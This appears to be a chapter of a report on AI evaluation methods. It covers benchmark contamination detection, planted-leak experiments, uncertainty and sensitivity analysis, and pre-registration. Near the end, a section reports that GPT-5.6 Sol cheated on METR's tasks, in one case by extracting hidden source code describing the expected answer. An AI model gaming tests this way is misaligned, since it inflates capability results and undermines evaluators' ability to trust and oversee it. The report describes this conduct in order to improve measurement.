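Text overlap is the most direct evidence of test content in training data, but only someone with access to that data can look for it. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes a small language model, searched the training data for runs of 13 and 20 tokens that also appeared in benchmark questions. It then grouped the questions by the share of each that matched, with fixed cutoffs at 20% and 80%. On DROP, a reading test, its larger model still scored 81.1 on 5,904 questions with no overlap.

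A clean result from such a search is only weak evidence that the training data contains no paraphrased test items. Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard filters, including those that developers of leading models have described, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Low loss is weaker evidence, since an ordinary sentence can have low loss even if the model was never trained on it. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a survey which found that loss-based methods can do no better than guessing on data used in pretraining. It also describes a stronger test, by Yonatan Oren and colleagues, which compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders. If the benchmark was not in the training data, the published order should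 be no more likely than the others. The test can show that the benchmark was in the training data, but not how much this raised the score.

Detecting test content that a model saw during reinforcement learning requires its own methods. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) tests such methods by adding half the problems from each of two AIME mathematics contests to a model's training data. A detector must then identify which problems the model saw.

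### When models recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applies an unusually strict completion test to four base models, which are models that have not yet had post-training. It covers 20 benchmarks and works as follows:

1. Show the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Turn off the usual stopping rules, so that it keeps writing after its answer until it reaches an output limit.
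3. Compare the extra text with the rest of the test set, leaving out anything that was in the prompt.
4. Count a test item as leaked only if the model writes the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together.

The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing but accepts no paraphrases. On programming problems, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count.

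ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. In one run it answered a problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example". This is very hard to explain without exposure to the test set.

The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores, calling the result an "Anti-Hack" score.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked (school arithmetic) | Original average, 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
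|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last.

Exact matching generally gives a lower bound on leakage, because a model can learn from a test item without reciting it perfectly, or might recite it only with a different prompt. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same questions as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked under exact matching, because the solutions rarely matched.

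WinoGrande is an exception in the other direction. It consists of paired sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that sees one can write the other without having seen it before. The researchers say these matches are not evidence of leakage, but still mark them wrong. By their figures, WinoGrande accounts for about a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

### Why the adjusted score is a penalty

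Marking leaked items wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them without the leak. ERNIE's results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, illustrate the effect. The model reproduced 34.6% of the questions. The published scores imply that it answered about 76% of those correctly and about 50% of the others. Marking the reproduced questions wrong lowers its score from 59.2% to an Anti-Hack score of 32.8%. If the reproduced questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its estimated score without the leak is about 50%, close to the other three models' scores of 48% to 51%.

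Leaving out the reproduced items on all 20 benchmarks, instead of marking them wrong, gives ERNIE an average of about 84, which would still put it in first place. That average may be too high, since a model that can recite most of a test set has probably seen the rest. But the fall to 68.55 clearly doesn't measure how much of ERNIE's apparent ability came from the leak. The Anti-Hack score isn't a guaranteed minimum for its ability either, because undetected leaks can still inflate it.

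Marking leaked tasks wrong can lead a team to make a false rule-out claim. Suppose a model above the cut-off succeeds on 24% of clean tasks, and half the test tasks have leaked. Marking the leaked half wrong lowers the model's expected score to 12%, which is below the team's pass line.

Dropping leaked tasks from the test is safer, but it can also bias the score. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates. If the same is true of the team's tasks, the remaining ones will be harder than average and the model will look less capable than it is. Evaluators can check for this by comparing how long people took on the dropped and remaining tasks.

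### Rewriting the test

Writing a fresh test avoids the need to identify leaked items. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of new problems that Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty (*A careful examination of large language model performance on grade school arithmetic*, 2024). According to Opoku and Banahene, accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K for some model families and hardly any lower for others. Al-Lawati and colleagues give the largest drop as 13%, probably from a different version of the study.

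A fall of this kind could come from memorised questions, heavy practice on similar problems, or harder new problems. Harder problems are a less likely explanation for GSM1k because some model families lost almost nothing. But a small test makes these comparisons noisy. If the team with 240 tasks wrote 160 new ones to check for the leak that turned 10% into 18%, the eight-point gap would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. At the usual 5% level, the comparison would detect the leak only about half the time.

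Rewording existing questions takes less work and allows a closer comparison, because each reworded question is paired with its original. It still needs a control, because rewording can change the difficulty. In one case that Opoku and Banahene cite, clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from the HellaSwag benchmark than on the originals.

Their own audit therefore includes new, private questions. They drew 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, and wrote two reworded versions of each. They also wrote 100 questions that had never been public and reworded those in the same way, to measure the effect of rewording alone. They fixed the rule for claiming a leak before testing any model.

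None of the five models met the rule. But in calibration tests, the rule detected a planted ten-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time, so a negative result is weak evidence. The intervals are more informative, because they limit the advantage on the public wording to at most about five points for four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and to at most 21 points for the other six.

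A more serious problem with rewording is that training on test questions can also raise accuracy on reworded versions. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions, using four random seeds for each model. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on versions the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two measures only the six-point difference. The researchers estimate that it misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

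### Experiments with planted leaks

Three other experiments in 2026 also exposed models to test content on purpose. Their results differ, partly because the models learned different things.

| Experiment | What the models saw | Gain on the original tasks | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeakScale* | Private answers to half of 2,048 task families | 3.2 to 10.7 points | 3.2 to 10.3 points when reworded; 2.8 to 5.6 when restructured |
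| *CleanScore* | Public wording of 100 arithmetic questions | 25 points | 19 points when reworded |
| *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* | Up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test set | A jump to the maximum at about 100 copies | None when reworded or renumbered |
| *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* | Four rewritten versions of each of 125 reasoning puzzles | 13 to 17 points | 10 to 11 points on unrelated puzzles from the same benchmark |

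*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. Each task offers four possible values for part of a program or database query, and only a private record shows which is right. Singh trained one version of a model on the records for half the task families and another version on the records for the other half. Every task was therefore familiar to one version and new to the other, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Without the record, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. The accuracy gains depend heavily on this artificial training, and Singh says they don't estimate the average effect of natural leaks on the web.

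In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. These models had almost no mathematical ability, so they probably memorised strings of text without learning anything that could still help if the question changed. Singh's models, by contrast, learned a fact that remained useful after the task changed. Larger models in ordinary use seem more likely to resemble Singh's, though no experiment here settles that.

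Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also cut scores, by a factor of about two at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination. An unusually sharp drop could therefore be a reason to check for contamination.

Checking only the base model for contamination may miss a leak that later inflates the released model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh data reduced the effect of leaked test content. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports the same pattern, but also that post-training brought the effect back, raising scores by up to four points.

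The result from Spiesberger and colleagues poses the most difficulty for correcting scores. They mixed duplicate puzzles into the training data at a rate based on their search of Olmo's data, and three models improved even on puzzles they had not duplicated, so dropping the leaked items would not remove that gain. For Olmo 3, part of the 11-point difference arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The models improved little on a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so this is weak evidence about whether its reasoning had improved more broadly.

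This is a reason for the team to hesitate before publishing its 80 development tasks so that outsiders can find faults in them. Training on those tasks could raise scores on the sealed ones, and the gain might not carry over to the real-world work the test is supposed to represent.

Contamination may do less damage when the aim is only to rank models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) separates a general rise in scores from changes in ranking, using 47 public models and 74 that researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. But a rule-out claim compares one model with a fixed cut-off, so even a rise that affected all models equally could change the verdict.

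### What to fix before the test

A developer has much more reason to look for leaks when its model fails than when it passes. If the team checks only after failures, it will remove successes from some models' scores and never add any. The custodian should therefore check every model for leaks before opening the scores, without knowing which tasks the model solved.

The plan should name the detection method and define what counts as a leak. The team can test the method by planting test items in the training data of an open model. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) does this with 200 planted questions and 200 that the model never saw, then varies the mix of the two in the audit. This measures how large the leaked share must be for the audit to detect it, but researchers have to train more models to learn how more contamination affects a model.

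The team also has to decide how much leakage voids the result. It might drop every family in which it finds a leak, up to a limit of four. If it dropped four, the remaining 36 families would contain 144 tasks, which would give about as much information as 76 independent tasks. A model could then succeed on at most 17 tasks and still pass. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have about a 76% chance of passing, slightly below the planned 80%. If more than four families had leaked, the result would be void and the custodian would use a replacement set.

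The team should write the replacement tasks before the first test. If it writes them afterwards, it will know how the model did and may unintentionally make them easier or harder. The simplest method is to write both sets together, assign task families to them at random and keep the second set off the developer's servers until it is needed. This roughly doubles the cost of the test set. A smaller reserve is cheaper, but a widespread leak would leave the team with too few tasks to support its claim.

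### Could a benchmark resist contamination?

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, and it can write an answer from that cache without reading the question again. Training normally needs the text itself, so benchmark makers could release the cache and one other internal state instead of the question. For this to work, recovering the text would have to be impractical, the model would have to answer as it would from the original question, and evaluators would have to be able to translate the cache for other models.

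All three are doubtful at present. Researchers have already recovered text from caches, although the attacks work less well on many newer designs. An easier attack may be to add an instruction to repeat the question, since a model that can answer a question from its cache can probably also repeat it. Translation between models could introduce errors that look like a lack of ability, which would make a rule-out claim falsely reassuring. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking the translated version against the original text, but this would require running the original on the model being tested, which is the exposure the method is meant to avoid.

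They also acknowledge that the method suits single questions better than tasks where an agent's actions change what it sees next. Many tests of dangerous capabilities use such tasks.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. A private test prevents direct copying but is harder for outsiders to check. Frequent replacement keeps tasks newer than the training data but makes results from different years harder to compare. Rewording takes the least work and is probably the weakest option. Opoku and Banahene cite a study of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that preserved the questions' meaning gave significantly better resistance to contamination across all the benchmarks tested. For a test that decides how much protection a model needs, sealed tasks with a ready replacement set are the better choice, even though they take the most work to write.

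## Measuring uncertainty and testing the assumptions

Even on a sealed test with no leaks, the same model could have earned a different score. The model might have done better on another attempt, or the random draw might have put harder task families in the test set. Uncertainty analysis estimates how much the result could vary for such reasons. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each assumption or choice changes the result. In the running example, the upper bound of 19.2% comes from an uncertainty analysis that assumed a correlation of 0.3 within families. Recalculating the bound with a correlation of 0.5 is a sensitivity analysis.

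*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) distinguishes variation due to sampling from the effects of deliberate choices. Variation from sampling tasks, for example, shrinks as the sample grows, and the uncertainty interval should include it. The effect of a deliberate choice, such as which model does the grading, stays the same however many tasks evaluators add. They should average over several options for that choice or report how the result changes between them.

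In Messing's safety example, three language models graded 141 responses. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. He projects that using three graders and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Much more repetition, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%.

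### Attempts, tasks and families

If each of *n* unrelated tasks gets *T* attempts, the variance of the average score is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nT*).

*B* is the variance between the tasks' true success rates, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the resulting errors data noise and prediction noise. More attempts per task reduce only the error from prediction noise, but more tasks reduce the error from both.

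In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools. Differences between attempts at the same question accounted for about 70% of GPT-4o's variance on the hardest questions and about 23% of GPT-5's on the easiest. If the variance between tasks (*B*) is five times the variance between attempts at the same task (*W*) and a team has 400 runs, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying ten tasks forty times each.

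Repeated attempts at the same task are a common source of false precision. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of 1,280 attempts, eight at each of 160 tasks. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points. If half the variance lies between tasks, the correct figure is 1.8 points, even before allowing for families. One of the formulas that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend wrongly treats attempts as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises averaging the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from those averages. He also warns against lowering the sampling temperature just to make answers more repeatable, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

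Related tasks need a further correction, the clustered standard error. Apart from a tiny adjustment, Miller's formula works like this:

1. Subtract the overall average from each task's score.
2. Add up the differences within each family.
3. Square each family's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of tasks.

Suppose the model solves 16 of the 160 test tasks. The ordinary standard error is 2.4 points, however the successes are spread across families. If they fill four whole families, each of those families has 3.6 more successes than the average family and each of the other 36 has 0.4 fewer, so the clustered standard error is 4.7 points. If sixteen families have one success each, it is 1.9 points. The low figure may be due to chance, so a cautious team would not use it to claim more precision than independent tasks would give.

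Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

No simple formula gives the uncertainty of a result such as a time horizon, which comes from a fitted curve. Evaluators can instead estimate it by resampling their own data. METR's version draws families first, then tasks, then attempts. For the team's forty families, the procedure would be:

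1. Draw forty families at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear more than once, and about 36% will not appear at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw four tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw as many attempts as it originally had.
4. Recalculate the whole result, including any weights and fitted curves.
5. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results. The middle 95% form a two-sided interval, and the 95th percentile is a one-sided upper bound.

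A team that uses an automated grader should also redraw the labelled attempts and recalculate the grader's error rates in each round. Otherwise the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the grader correction.

A simpler version redraws whole groups, such as task families, and keeps the contents of each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) redraws questions this way, keeping each question's paraphrases with it. Also redrawing the tasks within each family tends to widen the interval only a little, because differences between families already reflect which tasks each one contains.

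The bootstrap can't produce outcomes that are missing from the data. If a model fails every task, every resample contains only failures, and the interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 0%.

### Small samples and rare successes

The usual confidence interval, an average plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is also too narrow when successes are rare, because it relies on a normal approximation and estimates the spread from the observed score. The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds for independent tasks.

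| Method | 0 successes in 20 | 10 successes in 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, using the observed spread | 0% | 17.9% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 19.2% |
| Bayesian, treating all rates as equally likely at first | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Exact binomial | 13.9% | 19.6% |

The difference can change the verdict. With 11 successes in 83, the normal bound is 19.4%, so the team would clear the model. But a model with a true rate of 20% scores 11 or fewer about 7.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% limit on false reassurance allows. Wilson's method avoids most of this error by calculating the spread at the rate being tested instead of the observed rate. The team did the same when it set its original pass line.

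Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested methods for calculating uncertainty intervals on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 independent questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well.

With small samples of related questions, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model worked at every sample size. It gave each group its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and estimated the amount of scatter from the data. Bowyer and colleagues generated their data from the same kind of model, so the comparison favoured it somewhat. The team could simulate forty families with a true rate of 20%, count how often each method wrongly clears the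 AI model, and choose a method before the test.

### The benchmark's questions or the wider set

An interval also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test might have included.

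If the team ran each of its 160 tasks a thousand times, it would know the model's benchmark accuracy almost exactly. The model's generalized accuracy would remain uncertain, because forty families can't perfectly represent every task of this kind. The team needs generalized accuracy because its claim is about tasks of this kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

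Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. For the running example, such a model could be

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *m* + *f* + *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success on a task, *m* is the AI model's overall level, *f* is an adjustment for the family and *t* is an adjustment for the task. The adjustments average zero, and the program estimates how widely they vary. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, this approach often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, at the price of more assumptions.

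One of those assumptions is that the amount of variation is the same in every group of questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that some groups may contain nearly identical questions while others do not. The clustered standard error captures these differences directly from the data, whereas a basic mixed model uses one value for the variation in all groups. The paper suggests comparing the methods on held-out data.

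Evaluators also have to be careful when converting the fitted values back to a success rate. Suppose *m* is −2.5, the family adjustments have a standard deviation of 1.5, and tasks within a family do not differ. A family with an adjustment of zero has a success rate of 7.6%, but the average over all families is nearly 14%, because the easy families raise the average more than the hard ones lower it. A team that converted *m* alone would make the model look much less capable than it is.

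Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency across attempts at the same question. Language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. On the penguin questions, they were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their scores varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help more on a test like "Penguins in a Table", while repeating questions would help relatively more on one like "Formal Fallacies".

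### Changing assumptions, alone and together

A sensitivity analysis could proceed as follows:

1. List the choices behind the result, with the alternatives that an informed critic would accept.
2. Remove alternatives that would change the quantity being measured.
3. Change one choice at a time, and find the point at which the verdict changes.
4. Run combinations of the choices that mattered.
5. Report all the results, including any that reverse the verdict.

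In the running example, raising the correlation within families from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the effective sample size from 84 to 64. The corrected success rate stays at 10.3%, but the upper bound rises from 19.2% to 20.3%, so the rule-out claim fails. The bound reaches 20% at a correlation of about 0.44.

The test data can't show which correlation is right. With forty families of four, an estimate near 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.09 even if the scores were normally distributed, and rare pass-or-fail results would probably make it larger. A true value of 0.44 is therefore plausible, and the team's claim depends on an assumption the team can't confirm.

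Changing one assumption at a time can also miss a problem, so the table varies two together. It combines three values for the correlation with the possibility that the 300 labels used to check the grader carry only as much information as 150 independent ones.

| Correlation within families | Upper bound with 300 independent labels | Upper bound with labels worth 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.2% | 19.8% |
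| 0.4 | 19.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 20.3% | 20.9% |

Starting from the top left, a correlation of 0.4 leaves the verdict unchanged, and so do weaker labels. Together they reverse it.

Running all the reasonable combinations is called multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the term to Sara Steegen and colleagues, who applied it in 2016 to different ways of processing data. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers can leave out invalid or redundant combinations, and that all the analyses must estimate the same quantity. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to produce 4,392 analyses of one survey question about immigration and support for welfare. No single choice fully separated the positive results from the negative ones, so testing choices one at a time would not have fully explained why the results differed.

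The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists 29 planned choices in an AI safety evaluation, and even two options for each would give over 500 million combinations. The researchers ran 18 in their main analysis and 384 in an exploratory one, and acknowledged that both covered only part of the planned range. The proportion of analyses that support a claim also depends on which analyses are included, so it isn't the probability that the claim is true. In the table above, three of the six bounds are below 20%, but adding a row for a correlation of 0.2 would make it five of eight without any new evidence.

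### Variance-based indices

Sobol indices show how much each uncertain input contributes to the variation in a result. Analysts give every input a probability distribution, calculate the result for many combinations and compare two variances. The first-order index for an input *X* and a result *Y* is

variance of the average *Y* at each value of *X* / total variance of *Y*.

If the six cells in the table are equally likely, the correlation accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the upper bound and the labels for about one-third. The verdict equals 1 if the bound is below 20% and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1, 0.5 and 0 in the three rows, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the two columns. The correlation alone accounts for 6/9 of the verdict's variance and the labels alone for 1/9 (their first-order indices). The remaining 2/9 comes from their interaction, because the effect of one input depends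 on the other.

A total index adds an input's interactions to its own effect, which raises the figures to 8/9 for the correlation and 3/9 for the labels. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The first-order index alone would have made label quality look much less important to the verdict than it is.

The indices depend on the assumed probabilities and on which result the analyst studies. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, calculated the share of variance that came from uncertainty in a fitted medical model rather than from the limited sample used to validate it. Their formula has the same form as a first-order Sobol index. With the same model and patients, the share was 12% for one measure of prediction error and 78% for a measure of whether predicted risks were too extreme or too moderate. A team deciding whether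 to improve the grader or write more tasks should therefore calculate the indices for the result its decision depends on.

### METR's review of its own assumptions

In March 2026, METR published a review of the assumptions behind its time horizons. The review focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose results depended most on the choice of analysis because the model was closest to the limits of the task suite. The table gives the model's 50% horizon under several analyses. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the percentage change METR reported.

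| Analysis | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a separate slope for each AI model | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | – |
| Standard, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Shared slope, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

The result fell on private tasks mostly because they exclude five public machine-learning tasks. On four of those five, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the fall shows how strongly a few tasks can affect the result. METR's confidence intervals already include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so widening them for the private-task result would partly count the same uncertainty twice.

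METR also tried other curves for the relation between task length and success. For Opus 4.6, 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and 80% horizons by a factor of two. The shared slope, which did best in cross-validation, gives a 50% horizon about 30% shorter than the standard one.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths estimated without a successful timing are within a factor of four. The longest recorded tasks are probably overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. Capping task lengths at eight hours cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

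To estimate the full effect, METR used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Estimate the existing noise from tasks with several timings, or with both a timing and an estimate.
2. Multiply the recorded lengths by random factors to add more noise, making 200 datasets for each amount.
3. Fit the time horizon again on every dataset.
4. Fit a curve showing how the horizon changes as the noise increases.
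5. Extend that curve backwards to the point where there would be no noise.

For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve implies that doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57%. Removing the original noise would therefore divide the horizon of 11 h 59 min by 1.57, reducing it to 7 h 38 min. But across simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and METR can't rule out a true correction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

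The effects of the two changes overlap because both partly correct the same distortion. Applied alone, the shared slope lowers the horizon by about 30% and the noise correction lowers it by 36%. If the effects were independent, applying both would give a horizon of about 5 h 20 min, but the actual figure is 7 h 51 min.

METR also found that, until 3 March 2026, its fitting program used regularization that penalized steep slopes and made every curve too shallow. Fixing this cut recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20%. Trying several curves might not have revealed the error, because a penalty in shared code could affect them all. A better check is to simulate results from a model with a known horizon and see whether the program recovers it.

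Whether the differences between these analyses matter depends on the cut-off. All the estimates in the table are below 16 hours, though METR's confidence intervals may be too wide to support the claim that the true horizon is below 16 hours. If the cut-off were eight hours, the choice of analysis would determine whether even the best estimate was above or below it.

### How scoring changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon

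Three months later, one scoring choice had a far larger effect. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
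| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The interval for the standard method includes neither of the other estimates because it covers only variation in the data under one scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success measures whether the model can get a pass rather than whether it can do the task. Discarding the attempts isn't neutral either, because it left no data for several informative long tasks.

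METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give better evidence, whereas more attempts in the same environment wouldn't have resolved the problem.

### Robust results can still be wrong

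Evaluators sometimes vary the assumptions in a model of harm and find that its conclusion barely changes. That is reassuring about the assumptions they varied, but every version may share an error in an assumption they left fixed. For example, all of METR's alternative curves measure difficulty by human completion time, which METR calls a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for an AI.

The problem is worse in models of the damage from AI-assisted attacks. Suppose the inputs are ten attempts a year, a 5% chance that each succeeds and $100 million of damage per success. The model then predicts $50 million of damage a year. Varying the chance from 4% to 6% moves the prediction only between $40 million and $60 million. If the real chance is 50%, the prediction is too low by a factor of ten, and testing that narrow range would not reveal the error.

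Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that models of catastrophic AI risk, unlike flood models, can't be checked against records of past events. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper suggested sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute. If large changes in an input hardly affect the result, errors in that input may matter less. If the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally coherent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that neither property guarantees accuracy.

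They also argue that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions agree. This is reasonable if the models' errors are largely independent. But if the models all rely on the same experts or leave out the same kind of attack, their agreement should add little confidence.

The results can also be very unstable. One of the main co-authors on METR's original time-horizon paper notes that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The parameter describes how the pace of future growth will change, and there is little data to estimate it from. Sensitivity analysis can help forecasters identify the evidence they most need here, but they have to get that evidence elsewhere.

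Jackson and colleagues' most promising suggestion is to validate parts of a risk model separately. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a challenge, then compare the result with the risk model's estimate before using it to adjust the model. Once they have made that adjustment, the result is calibration data, and they need a new experiment for the next check.

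## Recording the plan, handling changes and making the decision

The team can clear the model if they assume a correlation of 0.3 within task families, but not if they assume 0.5. If they see both results before choosing an assumption, they will be tempted to choose the one that gives the result they like. Pre-registration means recording a study's plan, with a date, before anyone sees the results, so the choice can't depend on them.

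### What the plan should contain

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed template for such plans. It takes its structure from CRISP-DM, a guide to data-mining projects from the late 1990s, and adds pre-registration, which medicine and psychology use to guard against selective reporting. It has six phases, and evaluators register the first three before collecting any data.

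| Phase | What evaluators record | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | Purpose, system, metrics and acceptable uncertainty | Ordinary safeguards if the success rate is below 20%; at most a 5% chance of false reassurance; an 80% chance of clearing a 10% model |
| 2. Evaluation design | Tests, the reasons for choosing them, and the analysis | 160 test tasks in forty families; a grader corrected with 300 fresh labels; one formula for the upper bound; a correlation of 0.3 |
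| 3. Project plan | Timetable, resources and outputs, followed by registration | The custodian receives the dated plan before opening the test |
| 4. Data collection | Pilots, the full run and any changes | A few development tasks to check the tools, then one run of the frozen set-up |
| 5. Data analysis | The planned analysis, then checks on its assumptions | The upper bound, then the same bound with other correlations and weaker labels |
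| 6. Conclusions and review | The final report, with every departure from the plan explained | The verdict, all the runs and the alternative analyses |

The acceptable uncertainty in the first phase could be the width of a confidence interval, a significance level or the variation between repeated trials. Carro and colleagues don't cover how to turn a result into a decision about release, because that depends on the use. An error rate of 1% might be fine for software that classifies images and catastrophic for a self-driving car. A team making a rule-out claim therefore has to add some entries of its own:

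- the one analysis that determines the verdict, including the value of any assumption the data can't check;
- the other assumptions the team will try, and whether failing under one of them changes the verdict;
- what the developer will do if the result is inconclusive;
- how many test runs the custodian will allow, and how many leaked families make the result void;
- which faults the team may repair after the test opens, and who decides.

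The definition of pre-registration used by NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also includes reviewing and approving draft reports of the results before evaluators start work on the model. Drafting reports this early is a good way to find gaps in the plan. If the team had tried to write the paragraph for a bound that is below 20% under one correlation and above it under another, it would have noticed that it needed a rule for that case.

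Evaluators can post the plan in a public, time-stamped repository or share it privately with a review board, leaving out sensitive details. A team that can't publish its plan could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match the document if anyone altered it. None of these methods stops a team from running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback discourages this, since it is awkward to pass off a finished study as a plan when a reviewer asks for changes. In the running example, the custodian's access log is better protection because it shows when someone first opened the test set.

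The evidence for the template itself is thin. Carro and colleagues apply it to six cases, but five are existing studies that they fitted to the template afterwards and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the template can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not that it makes them more accurate. The argument for pre-registration rests mainly on experience in other sciences, where it tends to reduce false positives.

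### How official guidance compares

In January 2026 NIST released an initial draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests, and accepted comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes voluntary practices in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

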